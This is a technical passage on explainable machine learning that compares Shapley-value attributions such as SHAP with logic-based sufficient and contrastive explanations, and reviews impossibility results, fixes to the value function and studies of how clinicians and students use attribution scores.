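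Differences in how the SHAP values were computed may also account for part of the gap. Thackshanaramana used exact TreeSHAP for the trees and sampled KernelSHAP for logistic regression. When LIME was used for all the models on five of the data sets, the gap between tree–tree and tree–linear agreement was 0.078, compared with 0.261 for SHAP on all 24. Thackshanaramana attributes the smaller gap to LIME's use of linear approximations, but using one method for every model could also have contributed. Two neural networks had an average correlation of 0.552, hardly more than the 0.525 between linear models and trees, so disagreement within one type of model can be nearly as large as disagreement between types.

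Two models that gave the same output for every possible input would have identical Shapley values under any removal rule that uses only the outputs. The models in this study agreed on the class of certain instances, but they could assign different probabilities to them and respond differently when features changed. Their explanations can therefore differ and each still be right about its own model. It would be a mistake to present either explanation as the reason a defendant is dangerous.

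Thackshanaramana suggests warning users with a reliability score, which is the average rank correlation between the explanations from several models that make the same prediction. When four models had a score above 0.7, a fifth agreed with them 89% of the time, compared with 34% when the score was below 0.5. A low score means that another, equally accurate model could have given the defendant a different explanation, though the explanation may still be right about the model in use.

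## Shapley scores compared with sufficient reasons

The methods in the last section all give each feature a number. Logic-based methods also use subsets of feature values to explain a classification, but they find subsets that are enough to determine the class.

A set of feature values is *sufficient* if every input that shares those values gets the same class as the instance. A *sufficient reason*, or abductive explanation, is a sufficient set that stops being sufficient if any value is dropped. It can be read as a rule, such as "if income is low and there is no guarantor, refuse the loan". An instance can have several sufficient reasons of different sizes.

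A *contrastive explanation* is a set of features for which changing their values, with the rest fixed, can change the class, and no proper subset is enough. For OR at (1, 1), the sufficient reasons are {1} and {2}, because either input alone guarantees the result. The only contrastive explanation is {1, 2}, because both inputs must change to give 0. In the parity problem, the three relevant features together form the only sufficient reason, and each of them alone is a contrastive explanation.

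Every sufficient reason shares at least one feature with every contrastive explanation. Otherwise, changing the contrastive features could change the class while keeping all the values that guarantee it. The sufficient reasons are exactly the minimal sets of features that overlap with every contrastive explanation, and the contrastive explanations are exactly the minimal sets that overlap with every sufficient reason. The features that occur in at least one sufficient reason are therefore the same ones that occur in at least one contrastive explanation. Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, trace this duality to Raymond Reiter's 1980s work on diagnosing faults.

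A feature is *relevant* if it occurs in at least one sufficient reason, and *irrelevant* otherwise. An irrelevant feature is never needed to guarantee the class or to change it.

### An irrelevant feature with a score

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*, show that Shapley values can conflict with relevance. One of their examples, κ_I4, has four binary features, and the last two act as switches:

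- If x₃ = 0, the output is 1 only when x₁ and x₂ are both 1.
- If x₃ = 1 and x₄ = 0, the output is x₁.
- If x₃ = 1 and x₄ = 1, the output is x₂.

The output is therefore 1 on 0111, 1010, 1100, 1101, 1110 and 1111, and 0 on the other ten inputs. The instance is 0011, which has class 0.

The sufficient reasons are {1, 2} and {2, 4}. If x₁ and x₂ are both 0, all three rules give 0. If x₂ = 0 and x₄ = 1, the function either returns x₂ or needs both x₁ and x₂ to be 1, so it gives 0 again. The contrastive explanations are {2} and {1, 4}, because flipping feature 2 gives 0111 and flipping features 1 and 4 gives 1010, both of which have class 1. Feature 3 is irrelevant because it appears in none of these sets.

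For the Shapley values, Huang and Marques-Silva average over all values of the removed features with equal weights. The table gives v for all 16 coalitions:

| Known among features 1 and 2 | Neither 3 nor 4 known | 3 known | 4 known | 3 and 4 known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 3/8 | 1/2 | 3/8 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1/8 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Feature 3 raises v when it joins five of the eight coalitions that lack it and leaves v unchanged for the other three. With the Shapley weights, its score is

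1/4 · 1/8 + 3 · (1/12 · 1/8) + 1/12 · 1/4 = 1/12

Feature 4 raises v by 1/8 or 1/4 when feature 1 is known and feature 2 is not, and lowers it by the same amounts when feature 2 is known and feature 1 is not. These effects cancel, so its score is 0. The four scores are −1/8, −1/3, 1/12 and 0, which add up to the change from 3/8 to 0. The irrelevant feature gets a non-zero score, and feature 4 gets zero although it is relevant.

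Changing the removal rule doesn't necessarily resolve the conflict. With a fixed baseline of (1, 1, 0, 0), the opposite of the instance, the scores are −1/2, −2/3, 1/6 and 0, which still show it.

An irrelevant feature can even have the largest score. Suppose an alarm rings if the power is on and exactly one of three sensors reads 0. The power is on, all three sensors read 1, and the alarm is silent. The three sensor readings are the only sufficient reason for the silence, since with these readings the alarm stays silent whether or not the power is on. The power is therefore irrelevant, yet it scores +0.17, while each sensor scores −0.12. The function is another of Huang and Marques-Silva's, and the alarm is added here as an illustration.

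### How common the conflict is

Huang and Marques-Silva prove that an irrelevant feature can have a non-zero score for any number of features from three up, and the largest score for any number from four up. They also prove that both faults of κ_I4 can occur together for every even number of features from four up. To build a function with both faults, they replace x₁ with any non-constant rule and x₂ with a copy of that rule on new features, and keep the two switches.

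These proofs show that the conflict exists, but not that it is common. For ten features, the construction guarantees at least 65,534 functions with both faults, out of about 10³⁰⁸ possible ones. Huang and Marques-Silva describe their lower bounds as fairly loose.

Marques-Silva and Huang obtained exact frequencies for small functions by checking all 65,534 non-constant functions of four binary features at all 16 inputs. The last column below gives their count of each conflict divided by the number of function–input pairs. This is an upper limit on the share of pairs with that conflict, because one pair may contain several conflicts of the same kind.

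| Conflict | Functions with at least one case | Function–input pairs affected, at most |
|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant feature has a non-zero score | 99.7% | 75% |
| An irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one | 61.7% | 10% |
| A relevant feature scores zero | 11.9% | 4% |
| Both faults of κ_I4 | 4.0% | 0.5% |
| An irrelevant feature has the largest score | 1.9% | 0.2% |

Rankings here use the absolute values of the scores. Irrelevant features commonly have non-zero scores, but the most striking reversals are rare among functions of this size.

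Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, also examined decision trees trained on six small public data sets with binary features. They calculated exact scores for every possible input:

| Data set | Features | Inputs where an irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one | Inputs where most top-ranked features are irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| corral | 6 | 25.0% | 25.0% |
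| mux6 | 6 | 59.4% | 0% |
| 3of9 | 9 | 56.6% | 1.2% |
| xd6 | 9 | 56.3% | 25.8% |
| mof3710 | 10 | 3.1% | 0% |
| par5+5 | 10 | 32.3% | 0% |

"Top-ranked" means the top two of six features, or the top three of nine or ten. An irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one for 995 of the 3,200 inputs (31%). No relevant feature in these trees had a Shapley score of exactly zero.

This is good evidence that the conflict is not confined to specially built functions. However, the data sets are mostly artificial logical rules, and the percentages count every possible input equally, so they don't show how often the conflict would occur for a bank's actual applicants.

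The conflict also occurs in models with numerical outputs. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2024) gives a regression tree with two binary features. It returns 1 if x₁ = 1. Otherwise, it returns 3/2 if x₂ = 1 and −1/2 if x₂ = 0. At (1, 1), knowing x₁ alone guarantees the output. But learning x₁ first raises the average from 3/4 to 1, and learning it after x₂ lowers the average from 5/4 to 1. These two effects cancel, so x₁ has a Shapley score of 0, while x₂ has a score of 1/4.

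The problem can occur even without jumps like those in the tree's output. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026) show this in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* with a continuous model of two features between 0 and 2. Its output changes at a limited rate and is always 1 when x₁ = 1, yet the first feature again scores zero at (1, 1). They also report an argument that the problem can occur in models that are differentiable any number of times. Smoothness doesn't prevent this because the score measures how far x₁ moves the average output, while sufficiency depends on whether the output can still vary once x₁ is known.

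### Average effect and guarantee

A defender of Shapley values could reply that the two methods have different purposes. A sufficient reason identifies values that guarantee the class, while a Shapley value measures how far a feature value moves the average prediction as the values become known. In κ_I4, x₃ = 1 makes an output of 1 easier to reach, because only one of the first two inputs then has to be 1, and its score of 1/12 correctly measures that effect.

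The two answers also depend on different coalitions. Once a coalition is sufficient, learning another value can't change v. In their paper on the inadequacy of Shapley values, Huang and Marques-Silva point out that a Shapley value therefore comes entirely from coalitions that are not sufficient. Marques-Silva and Huang suggest that this causes the problem, and that an explanation should disallow some of these coalitions. But someone who wants to know how the evidence accumulates needs them, because they show what the model predicts before the known values are enough to determine the classification.

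*Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) responds to the objection that Shapley values are unrelated to logical explanations. It questions whether any interpretation of the scores could keep them from misleading people when the highest score goes to a feature that appears in no such explanation. It also cites Štrumbelj and Kononenko's own claim that a feature with no influence on the prediction gets a contribution of zero.

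Feature 3 changes both v and the model's output on other inputs (0111 gives 1 and 0101 gives 0). The dummy axiom concerns only v, so κ_I4 doesn't contradict it. But a reader could easily take "no influence on the prediction" to mean that the value isn't needed for this particular class, and κ_I4 shows that this reading is wrong. The critique doesn't refute the use of the scores as average effects.

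Taking signs into account removes some of the conflict. Feature 3's positive score points towards class 1, so a user looking for support for class 0 would pass over it. In the survey of four-feature functions, an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one about nine times as often when signs were ignored as when the two scores had to have the same sign. Marques-Silva and Huang consider the appeal to signs flawed because an irrelevant feature also plays no role in changing the class. In the alarm example, switching off the power would indeed not make the alarm ring. The positive score means only that the alarm is more likely to ring with the power on than with its state unknown.

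Another defence of SHAP is its record. In their 2026 overview, Létoffé and colleagues quote researchers who acknowledge its limitations but point to its contribution to discoveries in leading journals and to more than 34,000 citations of Lundberg and Lee's paper. They answer that "rigor cannot be established by popularity" and want the most significant conclusions based on SHAP reassessed. Popularity is weak evidence of rigor, but this critique applies only to studies that used the scores to decide which values a prediction depended on, and many studies use them for other purposes.

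Huang and Marques-Silva report that NeurIPS rejected their critique in 2023, and they encourage readers to look at the public reviews. *Communications of the ACM* later accepted a revised version of *Explainability is NOT a Game*.

### Repairing the scores

The critics' first papers presented Shapley values themselves as inadequate for explanation. By 2024 they had changed their view, and in *Towards trustable SHAP scores* Létoffé and colleagues attributed the problem entirely to the value function and kept Shapley's formula. *The Explanation Game* (2025) takes the same position.

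Their main replacement is

v_a(S) = 1 if S is sufficient for the class, and 0 otherwise

This resembles a vote, in which a coalition either wins or loses. The resulting scores are a version of the Shapley–Shubik index, which measures voting power. For κ_I4 at 0011, a coalition wins if it contains feature 2 and at least one of features 1 and 4. In a random order, feature 2 completes the first winning coalition two thirds of the time, and features 1 and 4 do so a sixth of the time each:

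| Value function | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average output | −1/8 | −1/3 | 1/12 | 0 |
| Sufficiency, v_a | 1/6 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/6 |

Létoffé and colleagues prove that v_a gives irrelevant features a score of zero and relevant features a score above zero. Adding a value to a sufficient set can't make it insufficient, so no feature has a negative effect that could cancel a positive one. They also prove that a value function based on contrastive explanations, which is 1 if changing the features in S could change the class, gives the same scores.

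A milder replacement, v_s, uses the probability that the class stays the same when only the values in S are known. Létoffé and colleagues tested it on six small decision trees with more than two classes. The ordinary SHAP tool ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one in 43 of 112 instances, but this never happened with v_s.

Much of that improvement may come from no longer treating class labels as quantities. One of the critics' examples has three features and classes numbered 0, 1, 4 and 7. The instance has class 1, which occurs exactly when the first feature is 1. Averaging the labels gives the features scores of 0, 1/12 and −1/2, so the only relevant feature scores 0. If the user explains the probability of class 1 instead, as attribution methods for classifiers normally do, the scores are 1/2, 0 and 0, and the conflict disappears.

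With only two classes, using v_s can change only the signs of the scores. In κ_I4, the probability of staying in class 0 is 1 − v(S), so the scores become 1/8, 1/3, −1/12 and 0. Feature 3's score is still non-zero, and feature 4's is still zero. Létoffé and colleagues leave open whether some of the known problems can occur with v_s in two-class models, but this example shows that these two can.

The stricter v_a removes the conflict by discarding information. It gives a coalition that makes the class 99.9% certain a value of 0, the same as one that leaves it at 50%. The scores are never negative, so they can't show that a feature value counted against the class. If every feature could change the class by itself, the only sufficient reason would be the whole instance, and every feature would score 1/n, however much their average effects differed.

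The scores based on v_a are also harder to compute. Létoffé and colleagues prove that computing them is NP-hard even for deterministic, decomposable circuits, for which Arenas and colleagues can compute ordinary Shapley values efficiently. This is expected, because any score that is zero exactly for irrelevant features would reveal which features are relevant, and deciding that is already NP-hard for these circuits.

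The tool nuSHAP therefore estimates the scores by sampling random orders of the features. For complex models, it also replaces the guarantee over all inputs with a check on a sample. A coalition passes if every sampled input that matches the instance on those features has the instance's class. The check is fast, but a coalition that passes may fail on an input outside the sample. If no other sampled input shares any of the instance's values, all features get the same score, as with conditional averaging.

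In their 2026 overview, Létoffé and colleagues compared the top five features from nuSHAP and SHAP on eleven data sets, using the same sampled inputs for both tools. Their similarity measure gives most weight to the top ranks and runs from 0 to about 0.97 in this comparison. The average was 0.84 for the iris flower data, about 0.7 for mux6, and 0.00 for images of handwritten digits. They conclude that the two tools' results are essentially uncorrelated.

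This claim is too strong for the small data sets, where the tools agreed much more than chance would predict. Random rankings would average about 0.41 with the four iris features and 0.30 with the six in mux6. On the images, the tools did choose different pixels. The comparison can't show which tool was right, because the two sets of scores measure different things.

### The costs of sufficient reasons

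Finding one sufficient reason takes only n checks. A program starts with all the feature values and tries to drop each in turn, keeping it only if the others left would not guarantee the class without it. For κ_I4 at 0011, trying the features in numerical order drops 1 and 3 and leaves {2, 4}. Trying them in reverse order leaves {1, 2}. The order of the checks, which has nothing to do with the model, determines which reason the program finds, and a user who sees only that one won't know that the other exists.

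Listing all the sufficient reasons may be impossible in practice. Suppose 40 binary features form 20 pairs, and the class is 1 if every pair contains at least one 1. When all the features are 1, a sufficient reason consists of one feature from each pair, so there are 2²⁰ of them, or about a million. The contrastive explanations are the 20 pairs, which are much easier to report. In other models, the contrastive explanations outnumber the sufficient reasons.

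Each check can also be difficult, because it must cover every input that shares the chosen values. For a neural network, this usually requires an automated reasoning program. Deciding whether a feature is relevant is harder still, because it means searching through possible sufficient reasons. Huang and Marques-Silva note that this problem is beyond NP in general, under standard assumptions, although it is easy for decision trees.

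The guarantee covers every combination of values, including those that never occur. In κ_I4, the only input with x₂ = 0 and class 1 is 1010. If that input could never occur, x₂ = 0 would be enough by itself to determine the class, and features 1 and 4 would become irrelevant. With conditional averaging over the other 15 inputs, the Shapley values would be about −0.08, −0.37, 0.07 and 0.05, each within 0.05 of its original value. Excluding a single impossible input can therefore change whether a feature counts as relevant while hardly changing the average effects. A user who knows which combinations can't occur can exclude them from the checks, but that knowledge is rarely complete for data with many correlated features.

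## What a user can infer from an attribution

Even in a linear model, a user cannot infer from a positive score that raising the feature's value would raise the prediction, or from a score of zero that the model ignores the feature. The marginal score in a linear model is the coefficient times the value's distance from the average. Suppose a bank's model lowers its prediction as debt rises. A customer with below-average debt then gets a positive score for debt, although borrowing more would lower the prediction. A customer with exactly the average debt gets a score of zero, however heavily the model relies on debt.

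Someone who knows that the model is linear and knows the average can correct for this by dividing the score by the distance from the average, which gives the coefficient unless that distance is zero. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) that no such correction works for every model in a flexible class. They were concerned about real uses of the scores, such as an analysis of cancer trials in which Liu and colleagues took Shapley values near zero to mean that the corresponding eligibility criteria had no effect on patients' survival.

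### Inference as a hypothesis test

Bilodeau and colleagues treat the user's inference as a statistical test. For example, a user may want to know whether a small increase in one feature would raise or lower the model's output. The user sees only the attribution scores and chooses an answer by applying a rule to them, which may be randomized.

Two numbers measure how good the rule is. *Specificity* is the lowest probability that the rule answers "raise", taken over all models for which "raise" is correct, and *sensitivity* is the same measure for "lower". Flipping a coin gives 0.5 for both, and always answering "raise" gives a specificity of 1 and a sensitivity of 0. The two numbers add up to 1 for any user who ignores the attribution scores.

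The theorem covers methods that are complete (also called efficient) and *linear*. A method is linear here if, when the model is a sum of one function per feature, each feature's score depends only on that feature's function. Integrated Gradients and Shapley values with marginal averaging meet both conditions. Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for conditional averaging but did not prove one.

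Under two assumptions, no rule for inferring a model's behaviour near an instance from a feature's attribution has a better guarantee than guessing, because the rule's specificity and sensitivity add up to at most 1. The first assumption is that the feature can vary around its value in the instance, and that the baseline distribution includes values outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about. The second is that the class of possible models is flexible enough to combine any behaviour inside that neighbourhood with straight-line pieces outside it. Neural networks with ReLU units can do this at a moderate size.

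### Same score, opposite slope

A model with one feature is enough to show why. Suppose the feature is spread evenly between 0 and 10 and the instance has the value 5. Efficiency then makes the feature's score equal to the prediction minus the average prediction. The three models below are linear between the values listed.

| Model | 0 to 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 to 10 | Average | Score at 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
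| A | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.32 | +0.28 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.32 | +0.28 |
| C | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.81 | −0.21 |

Models A and B have the same prediction and the same score at 5, but a small increase in the feature value raises A's output and lowers B's. Any rule based on the score must treat the two models alike, so it can't be reliably right about both. Models A and C are identical between 4 and 6, but their scores have opposite signs because the models differ far from the instance.

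Bilodeau and colleagues' proof generalises this example. For any behaviour near the instance and any number, they construct a model with that behaviour and that number as its score. They adjust the model outside the neighbourhood until its average output has the required value. Adding interaction scores to the explanation would not help, because the constructed models are sums of one-feature functions and so have no interactions under marginal averaging. Switching to another complete and linear method would not help either, because all such methods give these models the same scores. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) argues more generally that the usual axioms tend to lead to similar attributions.

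A worst case may be rare, so Bilodeau and colleagues also calculated averages over families of very simple models. One family is f(x) = ax² − x, where a is drawn from a standard normal distribution. The instance is x = 1, and the baseline has mean 0 and mean square m between 1/2 and 1. The score is a(1 − m) − 1, and the slope at x = 1 is 2a − 1. Their signs differ when a is between 1/2 and 1/(1 − m), which happens about 30% of the time.

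### Experiments on eight data sets

To test whether trained networks are better behaved than constructed ones, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight data sets, five of them tables (wine, credit approval, chess, proteins and abalone) and three of them small images. For 20 test examples per data set, they varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in either direction and recorded the network's actual response.

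They then used the attributions to judge whether increasing the feature would give a higher average output than decreasing it, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature. For almost every data set and question, SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tables, probably because both questions concern small changes. On the images, where each feature was a single pixel, all the methods did about as well as guessing.

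SHAP's failure on the first question may be partly due to the rule that turned scores into answers. The rule predicted that an increase would help if the score was above some threshold, regardless of whether the feature's value was above or below average. For a linear model whose values fall evenly on both sides of the average, the sign of the score would match the sign of the slope only half the time, although the slope could be calculated from the score and the average. The same reasoning may explain why Integrated Gradients generally did better with each feature's minimum as the baseline than with its mean. No value is below the minimum, so in a linear model a non-zero score would always have the same sign as the slope. But other researchers had used similar rules to decide which features to adjust, so the experiments are a fair test of that practice.

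### Running the model instead

A user can find out what would happen if a value changed by changing it and running the model again, but each run tests only one change. To find out whether any change within a range affects the output, the user can try random values in that range. This works if there is a known limit on how fast the output can change with the value, because an effect of a given size must then cover some minimum part of the range, and random checks will probably find it.

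A few runs of the model may be enough to test a single feature, but the number needed grows exponentially with the number of features that can change together. Bilodeau and colleagues consider ten pixels that might form a watermark on an X-ray. For a model whose output can't change faster than its input, they estimate that about 20,000 runs would detect a 1% response to changes of up to 5% in those pixels, with a probability above 90% and no false alarms. The same limit on the model would not make the attribution methods reliable, because the counterexamples can obey it too.

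### What the theorem leaves open

Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem concerns what users can infer from attribution methods that satisfy completeness and linearity. *The Attribution Impossibility* wrongly describes it as a proof that these properties "cannot coexist", although SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both.

The scores also remain correct for what they are defined to measure. In models A and B, the score of 0.28 is exactly how far the prediction exceeds the average. Users who want to divide that difference among several features can still use Shapley values. The theorem rules out a guarantee for inferences about nearby inputs when the user knows only that the model belongs to a flexible class.

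In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) call an explanation *informative* if it rules out some pattern of predictions on other inputs that the prediction alone allows. They prove that SHAP with marginal averaging is never informative for decision trees of unlimited depth when the features are continuous and every combination of values is possible, but that it becomes informative if the user knows a limit on the depth.

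An instance's SHAP scores depend on the model's average output and on its outputs for inputs that share at least one exact value with the instance. If income and age are continuous, two applicants almost never share an exact value. A deep enough tree can therefore put each of the other applicants in a tiny leaf and give each one any prediction without changing the first applicant's scores. The same problem remains with any finite number of explanations. A tree limited to depth K has at most 2ᴷ leaves, so it can't adjust everyone's predictions independently.

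This standard is demanding because an explanation must rule out some behaviour with certainty. A tree grown by an ordinary learning algorithm is unlikely to isolate every applicant in this way, so a score may still be useful evidence. Günther and colleagues leave probabilistic inference to future work and accept that explanations can help with exploring data or finding bugs. They recommend giving users information about the model's complexity along with the scores. A rule that guarantees the class throughout a region, much like a sufficient reason, is informative without this information, even for trees of unlimited depth.

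### When zero everywhere still isn't zero

Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, show that a feature's SHAP value can be exactly zero for every possible data point even though the model's predictions depend on that feature. Scientists often average a feature's absolute SHAP values over a data set and discard the feature if the result is small. They can therefore discard a feature that the model uses, however many data points they average over.

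A small table can illustrate this. Two features each take values from 1 to 4, and only the eight combinations in bold ever occur, all equally often:

| | x₂ = 1 | x₂ = 2 | x₂ = 3 | x₂ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ = 1 | **0.6** | **0.6** | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| x₁ = 2 | 0.8 | **0.4** | **0.4** | 0.8 |
| x₁ = 3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | **0.6** | **0.6** |
| x₁ = 4 | **0.4** | 0.8 | 0.8 | **0.4** |

On real data, x₁ determines the prediction, which is 0.6 if x₁ is odd and 0.4 if it is even. Knowing only x₂ doesn't help determine it. But for the input (1, 1), marginal averaging gives v(∅) = 0.5, v({1}) = 0.4, v({2}) = 0.5 and v({1, 2}) = 0.6. The first feature lowers the prediction by 0.1 if it becomes known first and raises it by 0.1 if it becomes known second, so it scores 0. The second feature gets the whole 0.1 increase from v(∅) to v({1, 2}). The same happens for all eight real inputs, because the outputs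 for impossible inputs cancel the effect of x₁.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that a feature is safe to discard if its score is zero for every combination of the features' individual values, including combinations that never occur. In practice, this means shuffling each column of the data independently before computing the scores. In the example, x₁ then scores 0.2 or −0.2 for the eight impossible inputs, and its average absolute score rises from 0 to 0.1. They also prove that a small average on the shuffled data limits how much the feature can matter, and that this holds for KernelSHAP even if it estimates the Shapley values inaccurately. A large average is harder to interpret, because the model may respond to the feature only on inputs that never occur.

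### Evidence from people

These results concern what users could infer in principle. In their later paper, Štrumbelj and Kononenko tested whether scores helped 122 computer science students understand a model. Each student saw seven examples with the model's predictions, then had eight minutes to predict its output for four new ones using only pencil and paper. The students did this first without scores and then with them.

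There were two tasks, each with three features. In one, the number of times a cricket chirps per minute depended only on the temperature. In the other, the share of insects killed depended on the type and amount of insecticide. Some students did the same task twice, while others switched tasks. The table gives the average rank of the students' errors, where a lower rank means a smaller error:

| Students | Crickets, without and with scores | Insecticide, without and with scores |
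|---|---|---|
| 56 first-years, same task twice | 36.0, 20.0 | 29.5, 26.5 |
| 52 first-years, different tasks | 30.8, 21.3 | 28.3, 23.8 |
| 14 fourth-years, different tasks | 7.8, 6.6 | 8.3, 5.7 |

All six differences were statistically significant at the 5% level. Practice may explain part of the improvement, because the scores always came with the second task. Štrumbelj and Kononenko consider this unlikely for the students who switched tasks, since both tasks were short and simple. The result shows that scores can help people predict how a simple model will behave on new inputs, but a classifier with dozens of interacting features would be a much harder test. In the cricket task, the two irrelevant features always scored zero, and the temperature's score rose from −60 at 12 degrees to +60 at 28 degrees, which made the rule almost obvious.

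The same group had already tried the method with doctors in 2009, when they applied it to predictions of breast cancer recurrence at the Institute of Oncology in Ljubljana, using data on 1,023 patients (Kononenko, Štrumbelj and colleagues, *Explanation and Reliability of Individual Predictions*, 2013). According to Robnik-Šikonja, the oncologists found the explanations useful and agreed with the contributions. Their agreement suggests that the model had learned medically plausible patterns, but it doesn't show that the explanations improved treatment.

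More recent studies have measured doctors' decisions. In *Clinical usability of an explainable AI decision support tool*, 20 physicians each judged ten lung cancer cases, first alone and then with a model's predictions and SHAP explanations. Their accuracy in predicting whether the disease would be controlled rose from 57% to 65%. They identified 87% of the positive cases, up from 72%, but also had slightly more false positives. Because the physicians saw the predictions and explanations together, the improvement could have come entirely from the predictions.

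A study can isolate the effect of an explanation only if one group sees the model's advice alone. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* included such a group and found that adding a list of important features did not significantly increase how closely doctors followed the advice. The advice alone may already have persuaded most of them, and several said the listed features seemed physiologically implausible. Even a significant increase would have been an improvement only if the advice was good.

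The type of explanation can also affect how persuasive a model's advice is. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, participants agreed with the model's advice at a rate of 0.63 when they saw feature contributions and 0.76 when they saw similar examples. Their rate of agreement with a standard clinical checklist was 0.42.

Explanations may improve people's decisions even if people don't use the information in the scores. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyses an experiment in which people tried to detect deceptive texts with a model's help. Highlighting words by their LIME scores improved people's decisions, but so did highlighting words at random. An explanation may help by drawing attention to the text or to the model's advice, so studies of Shapley scores should include random scores as a control.

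In the case reviews by Oliveira e Silva and colleagues, explanations raised people's confidence but not their accuracy, and the usual technical measures of explanation quality poorly predicted how clear people found the explanations. People may like the scores without knowing what they measure. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, heart specialists and other clinicians praised SHAP charts for their clear layout and for matching clinical experience, but one said, "I don't know what a SHAP value is."

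### Matching the tool to the question

Users are less likely to misread a score if they settle on a question before choosing a method:

| Question | Suitable tool | Main caution |
|---|---|---|
| How does the difference between this prediction and the baseline divide among the feature values? | Shapley values, reported with the baseline and the removal rule | The sign of a score doesn't show what a change would do |
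| What would the model predict if this value were different? | Running the model with the new value, or the gradient for a very small change | Changing the value in real life may also change other features |
| Can this feature be dropped from the model? | Average absolute SHAP values on data with each column shuffled | A large average may come from inputs that never occur |
| Which values are enough to guarantee this class? | A sufficient reason | There may be many, and each covers unrealistic inputs too |
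| Which features act together? | Interaction contributions, or an interaction index if there are too many to list | The scores of small groups may include parts of larger interactions |
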